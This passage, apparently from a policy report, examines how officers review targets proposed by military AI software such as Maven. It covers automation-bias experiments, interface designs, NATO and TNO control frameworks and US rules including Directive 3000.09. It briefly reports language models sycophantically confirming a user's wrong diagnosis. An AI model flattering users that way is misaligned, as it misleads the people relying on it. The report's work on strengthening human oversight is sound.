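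In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent initially to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67.3 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65 per cent to 41.3 per cent, which is below chance. Even a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box changed people's minds 65.1 per cent of the time.

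Some of these reversals were improvements, because the robot sometimes disagreed with a wrong answer. Participants had little chance of discovering that the robot was useless, since nobody told them which answers were right. If a person is right 72 per cent of the time, a good machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in about 32 per cent of cases, or roughly four trials out of twelve. The random robot disagreed in about six. Few people would notice the difference, especially while trying to remember the pictures.

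The study therefore shows how readily people who are unsure defer to an adviser of unknown quality, not that people will ignore clear evidence because a machine tells them to. An officer who has never seen the software's error rate, and rarely learns whether earlier targets were correct, is in a similar position. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the simulated deaths seriously.

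### What makes people rely on the machine

People relied more on the AI when they were uncertain. In Holbrook's first experiment, participants who reversed their answer had been 49 per cent confident in it on average, compared with 66 per cent for those who kept theirs. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25 per cent of the time.

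There is only limited evidence that time pressure makes people defer more to a machine. In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, which gave people less time or hid more of the aircraft, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues studied people planning missile strikes. Under time pressure, participants consulted the automation more often, but there was no statistically significant change in how they solved the problem. Even if haste and a heavy workload don't make people trust the machine more, they can still reduce the number of errors people catch, because a reviewer cannot find a contradiction in a file they have no time to open.

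A good record can also make people less careful, because software that has never missed anything gives them little reason to keep looking for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier findings that false alarms and missed events have different effects on how people use an aid.

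What people hear about a system's testing also affects how they respond to it. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but the adviser was wrong equally often under both descriptions. The cadets' caution would help in practice only if the military gave them accurate information about the system.

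In an experiment with two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because people can learn to question a recommendation on the screen, but nothing prompts them to look for one that is missing. Such training might therefore help an officer using Maven question a doubtful target, but not notice a missing warning.

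Feeling responsible can lead people to check a machine's advice or to defer to it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable for their performance in a simulator, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of this attempt, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Amoroso and colleagues and the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* both describe the danger that commanders may follow the AI to protect themselves from blame. Making officers answer for the outcome may therefore increase checking only if "the system recommended it" is not an acceptable excuse.

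### From a simulator to a targeting cell

None of these experiments reproduces real target review. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats. Only four of the 81 Australian cadets had combat experience. Real reviewers can examine more evidence, often for longer than ten seconds, and know that people will die if they are wrong. But they work long shifts, and their superiors may want more targets. These differences could make real reviewers better or worse than the volunteers at catching errors.

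Real approval also involves several people, but Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation had not reported, and to follow its directions when other information contradicted them. Two pilots in a cockpit look at the same instruments. A targeting team might do better if its lawyer or intelligence analyst used separate sources, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

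Asking officers whether they check the software's advice is not a good substitute for testing them, because people can sincerely believe they checked something when they did not. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, no participant who received advice from a robot mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These accounts may be accurate, but the pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues were likely to "remember" seeing instrument readings that had never been there.

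### How many wrong targets get through

The effect of review can be calculated, at least roughly. Let N be the number of targets the software recommends, e the share that are wrong, and c the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Then:

wrong targets passed = N × e × (1 − c)

If 10 per cent of 1,000 targets recommended by the software are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, 50 wrong targets pass review. If reviewers are rushed and catch only 20 per cent, 80 pass. The table shows how other changes affect the result. All the figures are illustrative, since no military has published the share of errors its reviewers catch (c).

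| Situation | Targets (N) | Wrong (e) | Caught (c) | Wrong targets passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Hasty review | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 80 |
| Hasty review, better software | 1,000 | 4% | 20% | 32 |
| Five times as many targets | 5,000 | 10% | 50% | 250 |
| Five times as many, hasty review | 5,000 | 10% | 20% | 400 |
| Five times as many, hasty review, better software | 5,000 | 4% | 20% | 160 |

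Better software can more than make up for worse review. In the third row, reviewers catch only one error in five, but fewer wrong targets pass than at the start. Software that was wrong less than 5 per cent of the time would pass fewer than 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations even without review. This is a serious argument for spending money on accuracy, and anyone who insists on human review whatever the consequences would overlook it.

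The argument depends on knowing e under the conditions of the current war, and the accuracy of detectors can fall sharply in snow or unfamiliar terrain. If Lyell and Coiera are right, improving the software will also make reviewers less alert, so part of the gain will disappear. The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. If the software and the reviewers rely on the same outdated database, they will make the same mistake, and c for that kind of error could be close to zero even if the average is high.

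Even if neither rate changes, five times as many targets produce five times as many wrong ones, and the number of wrong strikes affects civilians more directly than the percentage. The larger list also contains five times as many correct targets, which may shorten the war. But volume can make review worse. If the same staff must review 5,000 targets in the time they once had for 1,000, the realistic comparison is between the first and fifth rows, where the number of wrong targets rises from 50 to 400.

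The formula does not count the correct targets that reviewers reject, which matters when interpreting the Israeli experiment. Suppose wary reviewers reject one recommendation in five without being able to tell correct targets from wrong ones. Out of 1,000 targets, they would stop about 20 of the 100 wrong ones, but also about 180 of the 900 correct ones. Their value of c would be 20 per cent only because they approved fewer targets. Good review means rejecting a much larger share of the wrong targets than of the correct ones, and a general distrust of software does not guarantee that. The formula also does not count anything the software failed to show.

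Shereshevsky raises a concern that would remain even if e were zero. The law does not require armies to attack every lawful military target, and they have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike them all. Software that produces targets as fast as the Gospel reportedly did weakens that limit. A force could identify every target correctly and obey the law in each attack, yet still cause far more destruction than before. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would have held back without the software.

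## Designing interfaces that make review real

What the screen shows and what the procedure requires partly determine how many of a machine's mistakes a reviewer catches. A military can change both without waiting for better algorithms. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from medicine and online experiments, so it is only a rough guide to their effects in a targeting cell.

### Dates on the record and holds on old targets

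The simplest proposal is to show provenance beside every target. The reviewer would see when the place was last photographed, when someone last checked what it was used for, who checked and what source they relied on. The photograph and the check need separate dates because a single "last updated" date might reflect only a spelling correction, and a fairly recent image can accompany a much older description, as may have happened with the school in Minab. Showing provenance helps reviewers meet the test of knowledge and saves them time finding out how old the evidence is.

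Research on explanations suggests that making checks easy matters a great deal. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the machine's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats this as a trade-off between effort and benefit. By the same reasoning, showing an old and a new image side by side should help a reviewer more than a paragraph about how the detector works. The main burden is clerical, because somebody has to enter the dates, and many old records have none.

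Showing a record's date does not stop anyone from approving an old record. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date. A stricter rule would remove a stale record from the list of targets that can be approved until someone had vetted it again. This would strengthen the power to refuse, because the strike would stay on hold even if a busy officer ignored the problem and nobody objected.

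Small differences in effort can strongly affect what people accept. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with an AI, requiring one extra click to override the AI raised acceptance of its advice by 22.9 percentage points. Real officers may react less strongly than simulated psychologists, but a screen that requires one click to approve a strike and a typed reason to reject it probably favours approval. A designer worried about wrong strikes would put the extra step on approval.

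The work of re-vetting is easy to estimate:

daily staff time = (number of targets ÷ days between checks) × time per check

Checking 10,000 fixed targets every 90 days, at 20 minutes each, would take about 37 hours a day, or the work of five analysts. These figures are invented, and a careful check of a complicated site would take much longer. A force could also check some places more often than others, since a building in a town is more likely to change its use than a bunker in the desert. However often a site is checked, the analyst should have to add evidence from outside the record. Analysts reviewed the Minab site several times after 2019 without correcting its entry.

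Holds on targets could cause alarm fatigue. A psychiatrist writing in Psychiatric Times (2026) describes watching a nurse swipe away a dashboard of high-risk patients without looking at it, because she had four deteriorating patients and a fifth who was refusing medication. If holds covered most of the target list, they would also be dismissed without review, because commanders would demand a button that released them all. Regular re-vetting keeps the number of holds down. The override should also release only one target at a time and require a senior officer to give their name and a reason.

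### Asking for a judgment before showing the machine's

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made participants click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

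| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. It did not improve the overall score, because people also made less use of the AI when it was right. Judging from the averages, they picked the correct ingredient about 67 per cent of the time in those cases, compared with 72 per cent for those who saw the explanation immediately.

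In a quiz about food, rejecting good advice is as bad as accepting bad advice. In planned targeting, a wrong approval can kill a family, while a wrong rejection often means a delay, so forcing may be more useful there than the unchanged score suggests. The last row of the table most closely resembles target review, because an officer who doubts a target can stop the strike without knowing what the building is. If the same rates applied to 100 wrong targets, reviewers would approve 64 with explanations and 48 with forcing.

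The benefits of forcing designs, which make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation, might not apply to targeting. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't. They found no significant difference between the three designs they tested, so their experiment does not show that having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation works better than making them wait for it.

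Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed everything immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who liked and trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong. A military that chooses software based on its officers' preferences could therefore end up with the version that makes mistakes harder to catch.

The reviewer could first see the target image without the machine's label and write down what the place is and what evidence in the image supports that. The software would then reveal its answer. This would test what the reviewer knows about the target and record their judgment before they see the machine's. It would add perhaps a few minutes per target, and it would not help if the reviewer copied the answer from an old database entry.

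Explanations alone are a weaker remedy. They can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong, according to *AI Watchdog*. A medical review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy. An explanation seems most useful when it points to something the reviewer can quickly look at.

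### Scores, alternatives and the wording of a label

Showing reviewers how confident the machine is may not help them much. When Buçinca and colleagues tested this, people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. A confidence score also has to be calibrated, so that about seven in ten detections scored 0.70 are correct. A score calibrated in one country may be misleading in another.

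The runner-up may be more useful because it gives the analyst something to look for. An analyst who sees "Launcher 0.71, drilling rig 0.22" can check for drill pipes. For proposed actions, Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO recommended showing the pros and cons of several options so that users view the AI more critically, according to a panel summary in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). For the drilling yard, the options could have included watching it for another day. Van Diggelen also warned that too much information leaves users no time to consider it, so a screen might show two alternatives and keep the others one click away. Support for this proposal is mostly expert opinion.

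The evidence on how to word AI advice is better. *Just Following AI Orders* reports an experiment in which people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. The 954 participants included 438 clinicians, according to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*. Without advice, participants' decisions were unbiased. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the algorithm only flagged a feature of the case.

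A targeting screen could similarly display "long tube on a lorry" before anyone calls the object a launcher, and call a location a "site" until a person has validated it as a target. This would slow the process somewhat. It could also deprive reviewers of good advice. The experiment did not test for this problem, because its participants had no bias of their own for the machine to correct.

### Second reviewers and limits on workload

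A second reviewer helps meet the test of knowledge only if that person can learn something the first did not. Suppose 100 proposed targets are wrong and 900 are correct, and each reviewer independently rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the correct ones. If either reviewer can stop a strike, adding the second cuts the number of wrong targets that pass from 50 to 25, but raises the number of correct ones stopped from 90 to 171. Sending disagreements for another look, instead of rejecting those targets outright, would recover some of the correct ones.

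Two reviewers should each give an answer before seeing the other's, even when one of them is a language model. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a doctor's stated diagnosis can steer a model towards a wrong answer, which then seems to confirm the diagnosis. It suggests recording both judgments before sharing them, though it presents this as an idea to test. An officer who asks Maven's language model to confirm that an object is a launcher might get similar false support.

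Limiting the number of targets per reviewer helps ensure that each target gets enough time. If each target needs at least 12 minutes and a reviewer spends six hours of a shift on review, the limit is 30. Sixty reviewers could then handle 1,800 targets a day, more than American forces struck on the first day in Iran. Handling 5,000 a day would take about 167 reviewers. The number of reviewers would therefore limit the pace of a campaign, which commanders will dislike but which may be appropriate. On the panel that Woodcock summarises, Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked whether the laws of war set a speed limit of this kind.

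A daily limit on targets does not ensure that reviewers use the time it gives them. A limit of 30 or 40 targets a day might have changed very little for the Israeli officer B., who spent 20 seconds checking each one.

### TNO's patterns and NATO's requirements

These remedies assume that a person reviews each target, but people can also control a machine in other ways. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) uses five "team design patterns" to set out what each way demands of people.

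| Pattern | How people exercise control | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person directs or supervises the machine as it acts | An accurate picture of the current situation and a reliable link |
| Distributed real-time | A team does this together | A complete picture across the team and good communication |
| Prior | A person gives precise instructions, then the machine acts alone | The ability to foresee what the machine will meet |
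| Goal-based | A person sets a goal and the machine chooses how to reach it | Foresight, and an understanding of how the system turns goals into actions |
| Human-machine teaming | People and machines coordinate throughout the task | Justified trust, and AI that can work as a teammate |

Van Diggelen and colleagues' example of prior control is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for a particular type of radar for up to two hours and attacks it without further instructions. The user has to foresee only what might happen in those two hours, and the weapon is not meant for unpredictable places such as cities. They argue that a force needs a compelling reason to move down this table, because each step makes the system more complex and responsibility harder to assign. Adding people, such as a second reviewer, takes extra hours and can also make it harder to say who is responsible.

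The patterns describe robots, but they are also useful for decision support. A commander who approves one target with the help of analysts and a lawyer exercises distributed real-time control. The officers who reportedly set Lavender's threshold exercised something much closer to prior control, since one setting affected the outcome of thousands of later cases. Prior control requires a predictable environment. Gaza was unpredictable, and the quick check of each name could not make up for that.

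TNO has also tried to measure control. In a study by Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), participants played doctors deciding which patients got scarce hospital beds in a pandemic. An AI agent either advised them, handled the patients they assigned to it, or handled all patients after receiving instructions. The researchers measured whether participants felt in control and whether decisions followed the guidelines and matched the participants' own moral values. Participants felt more engaged and followed the guidelines more closely when the agent advised them or handled only assigned patients. When it handled all patients, they reported a lighter moral burden, which might be a bad sign in a targeting cell. The researchers warn that following the rules is only weak evidence of control, because a team can do so by coincidence. For the same reason, a completed checklist does not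 show that anyone judged the target.

NATO researchers have come closer to writing requirements that engineers can test. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* describes six dimensions of human control: freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system (including the provenance of its information), and the ability to predict its behaviour. The NATO group turned each into draft requirements. Under one, a system "SHALL" provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed phrase with a measurable criterion and test it, usually with real users.

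For target review, the criterion might be that eight out of ten trained officers notice within ten minutes that a building's use has changed. These figures are invented, and agreeing on real ones would be the difficult part. The six dimensions cover knowledge, time and the power to refuse, but not traceable responsibility. Boardman and McNeish treat that separately, as something to record during operations.

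The NATO group's final report came out on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). It identifies 17 possible methods, from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness, and concludes that no single solution fits every system, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. Its "bow-tie" model, which connects the individual operator with the system, the organisation and society, supports Ekelhof's view that control extends well beyond the last person before the weapon, but does not provide the missing numbers.

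### Logs and planted errors

Palantir's log records changes, but a review log would also record which images and notes each person opened, for how long, and what the screen showed at the time. After a strike like the one in Minab, an investigator could use this record to tell whether the approving officer had seen how old the data was, which would help meet the test of traceable responsibility.

Junior staff have good reason to fear such a log, because it would record an analyst's 20-second review in detail but not the superior who shouted for more targets. Boardman and McNeish use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person an organisation puts in a system mainly to absorb the blame. To avoid this, the log has to cover senior people's decisions too, by recording who set the quota and the threshold, who configured the screen and who released a held target. The Vincennes's tapes had a similar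 gap, because they left out the captain's display.

The time a file stays open is also a poor measure of attention. If a command requires ten minutes per target, reviewers will learn to open a file and do something else.

Designers can test directly whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes by planting errors among its suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that could serve as a model. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

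A targeting team could run a similar test with old cases in which investigators know the truth, adding an outdated description to some and a wrong label to others. The share of planted errors the team catches is an estimate of c in the formula for wrong targets passed. The test should also count how many correct targets the team rejects, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The test has to run on a separate copy of the system, because a fake target in the live system could get somebody killed.

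Estimating how often reviewers catch errors takes a fair number of planted cases. A team that catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 per cent. Reviewers who know they are being tested will also be more alert than usual, and they may learn to recognise the planted cases. An outside team could make the cases harder to recognise by regularly changing the errors. Even then, a team that is good at spotting mislabelled lorries might not notice a school in a former barracks.

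### One old record on two screens

In a hypothetical case, an army's radio station on the edge of a town closed six years ago and a bakery moved in. The database still lists the building as a "communications site", although a satellite photographed it last week.

With a permissive screen, staff can approve the site while following the procedure at every step. The entry appears as a red icon with a warning that the intelligence may be out of date. The same warning appears on 300 other entries, and an officer under pressure to finish the list dismisses all the warnings together. The software ranks the site highly because communications matter to the enemy. A reviewer opens the record, sees last week's image of an intact building at the right coordinates and approves it. The lawyer finds no protected place nearby, and the commander approves the site in a group of 40.

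In an interface that demands careful review, the target's record shows that the image is a week old and the description is six years old. The description is older than the limit allows, so the software puts the target on hold. An analyst sees the image without the old description and has to say what the building is used for now. She notices delivery vans and a queue at the door, finds a bakery on a public map, and writes down "bakery" before the software shows her the old description, "communications site". Because the two conflict, the case goes to a colleague who has not seen her answer. He checks recent signals intelligence and finds no military transmissions. The target stays on hold, and the commander sees why and can choose to have the building watched for longer.

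The outcomes differ at the hold, where the first screen relied on someone noticing the problem and objecting, while the second required someone to establish that the site was still military. That extra work might take 40 minutes. The second screen could still fail if the bakery had no sign, the old mast still stood on the roof and the public map was blank, because both analysts might confirm the old description in good faith.

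### What delay costs

If the army had still been using the building, the hold would have left it transmitting for hours or days, perhaps directing fire at soldiers. This is the most serious objection to demanding interfaces, because the people who die during a delay are as real as the people in the bakery. A rough rule is that a check is worth its delay when

p × c × H > D

where p is the chance that the record is wrong, c the chance that the check would reveal it, H the harm of a wrong strike and D the expected harm from waiting. Nobody can measure these terms precisely, and adding up lives in this way leaves out much that matters. But the rule does show why one procedure cannot suit every target. For an old entry about a fixed building, p may be substantial and D is often small. For a launcher that is about to fire, D is very large, and a long check could cost more lives than it saves.

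A force could have a faster procedure for targets that pose an immediate threat to its soldiers, with fewer checks beforehand and a compulsory review afterwards. Officers in a hurry would have an incentive to call every target urgent. The command could watch for this by counting how many fixed buildings went through the faster procedure, since a building that has stood in the same place for years rarely warrants it.

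## US rules: Directive 3000.09 and the civilian-harm programme

No published US rule requires software that recommends targets to show how old its evidence is, hold back a target whose record is out of date, or log what a reviewer opened. The Pentagon has rules on operator screens and testing, but they apply to weapons. It also had a programme that put people into target planning to look for civilians, until the Trump administration dismantled most of it in 2025. In 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite of the weapons rules, and committees in both chambers of Congress drafted their own changes.

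### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The weapons rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its drafters wanted to prevent "unintended engagements", attacks that nobody meant to make. The Federation of American Scientists quoted their list of possible causes, which includes human error, coding mistakes and enemy cyber attacks.

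Both versions of the directive define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, chooses and attacks targets by itself. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if a person supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires that the design of both kinds let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government explained in a 2018 paper for UN talks that the right level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision had missed a chance to clear up such ambiguities.

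The flexibility is justified because a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile calls for a different kind of judgment from a planned strike on a building. But the standard is easy to meet because it only requires a design that allows judgment. A system can comply even if the officers who use it approve each recommendation within 20 seconds.

The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are more demanding. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the system under realistic conditions, and the military must establish training and tactics for its use. These steps should give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it will stay within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further operator input before continuing.

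The directive also requires that trained operators can readily understand the system's screen, that the screen shows the system's status, and that there are clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements mostly concern the state of the machine. A screen could meet them by showing that every sensor is working, even if it didn't show that the description of the target is six years old.

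Autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden attack. The second exemption seems to cover guns like the Phalanx.

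None of these rules bans a weapon. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, ran the Pentagon's emerging-capabilities policy office in 2023. He called the directive's revision "not a major policy change" and told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive also binds only the Pentagon, so it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones for years, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out.

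### Why software that recommends targets mostly falls outside

A lawyer might have to decide whether the directive covers the software that, in the drilling-yard example, labelled a rig as a launcher and proposed an aircraft to strike it.

1. The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The software analyses images and ranks targets but fires nothing, so on the ordinary reading the lawyer can stop here.
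2. The lawyer might instead count the software, the aircraft and the missile as one weapon system. It would still not be autonomous, because an officer selects the target.
3. It would then be semi-autonomous. The directive's definition of that class expressly includes weapons that identify potential targets, point them out to operators and help to prioritise them, as long as the operator keeps the decision to select. The rules on design, testing and screens would apply, but not the senior review.
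4. The definition does not ask how the operator decides. An officer who accepts 40 recommendations as a group has selected those targets just as much as one who studied each of them for an hour.

| Requirement in the directive | Autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous weapon | Software that only recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design allows appropriate human judgment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Realistic testing | Yes | Yes | No |
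| Understandable operator screen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Senior review | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |

The directive requires senior officials to approve a missile twice if it uses a detector to search for launchers and attacks them by itself, but it requires no approval for putting the same detector in the Maven Smart System, where it can affect thousands of strikes. This distinction makes sense if an officer reliably catches the detector's mistakes, but the experiments and the reports from Gaza give reasons to doubt that officers do.

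The boundary is also less firm than the table suggests. Maven can send orders straight to a launcher, and General Donahue, whose corps tested it, has agreed that it is a weapons system. If the Pentagon's lawyers classified it as one, at least the rules on testing and screens would apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes something similar: treating the software that carries a target from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, and changing the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to match.

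### The rules that apply instead

A strike that began with a software recommendation still has to comply with the law of war, which the Pentagon interprets for American forces in its *Law of War Manual*. According to the manual, the rules on attacks impose duties on people, not weapons. Article 36 argued from the same premise for limits on machines, whereas the Pentagon concludes that commanders' existing duties can cover new technology. Since 2023 the manual has also told commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. This presumption is useful when there is no information, but a wrong database entry also counts as information, so the presumption would have helped at Minab only if somebody had questioned the entry.

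Targeting doctrine adds vetting and validation, but vetting is optional, which is a weakness. The military's instruction on collateral damage then takes planners through a series of questions. In an older, public version, the planner first asks whether the target can be positively identified. Only then does the planner consider which civilians and protected objects are within range of the weapon, whether a different weapon or angle would spare them, how many people might die, and whether a more senior officer should decide. These later questions all depend on the first answer, so a planner can calculate the blast around the drilling rig perfectly and still be assessing an attack on the wrong target.

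Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, but commanders and political leaders can change them quickly and often keep them secret. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that he had eased limits on air strikes and raids. The new directive let forces target people other than senior leaders of terrorist organisations, according to The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*. When the category of permitted targets is wider, recommendation software can flag more people, as happened in Gaza when the army made junior militants eligible.

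The Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI, which apply to decision support as well as to weapons, but it has struggled to staff the plan for putting them into practice. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that Congress's auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. The auditors also found that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts in February. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities had got in the way, including guidance on generative AI.

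### People whose job was to look for civilians

Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan in August 2022, a year after the drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. The plan addressed civilian harm through staffing and planning, setting up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placing specialists in the commands that run operations.

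The plan called for target planning to include real-time mapping of where civilians were and a detailed analysis of the risks before an attack, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. It also provided for teams to study the civilian surroundings of an operation, such as water and power supplies, and for measures against misidentification and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). Wes Bryant, a senior adviser to the programme, had been a targeting specialist in special operations.

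These specialists could give a commander an independent check, which another signature on the same record cannot. In the drilling-yard example, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all relied on the label "launcher". A specialist mapping the neighbourhood would have started with the people in it, and might have asked why a family lived in a hut beside a missile launcher.

The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, before it was fully operational. Central Command reportedly cut its team from ten people to one. The quick check of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken ten people about two working days, and one person 21. Even the larger team would have had other duties, so it might well have checked only the doubtful cases.

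Hegseth's stated reason for such changes is that the armed forces should concentrate on "lethality", their ability to kill the enemy. In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, he promised an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". A serious argument for looser rules is that the strictest American limits on civilian harm came from counterterrorism, where a commander could often wait days for a better moment to strike. A force fighting another army may lose soldiers while it waits, and its officers may hesitate if they expect lawyers to question every decision. This argument concerns who may approve a strike and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. It is a weaker reason to remove the people who find out whether civilians are there, because hitting a school instead of a naval building does not help the armed forces kill the enemy.

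Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. Some of them had worked on the programme and had reason to think well of it, and because it never fully operated, there is no record against which to check their claim. It is also impossible to know whether a team of ten would have looked at the Minab site.

*DTM-26-001*, a June 2026 memo from the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), still lists the 2023 instruction on civilian harm among its references. This suggests that the Pentagon had not formally cancelled the instruction, although few people remained to carry it out.

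### The "AI-first" order and the rewrite of the directive

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy treats moving slowly as more dangerous than using imperfect AI, and its leading projects include AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes. Hegseth also told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, took this to imply that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

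Directive 3000.09 did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum's aims include weapons that respect the chain of command and AI that is reliable and controllable, and commanders at every level remain personally accountable for the memorandum's obligations.

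Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks to American and allied forces if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public standard.

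### What Congress has proposed

Congress sets much of defence policy through an annual authorisation act. The fiscal 2026 act, now law, has a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The fiscal 2027 bills go further.

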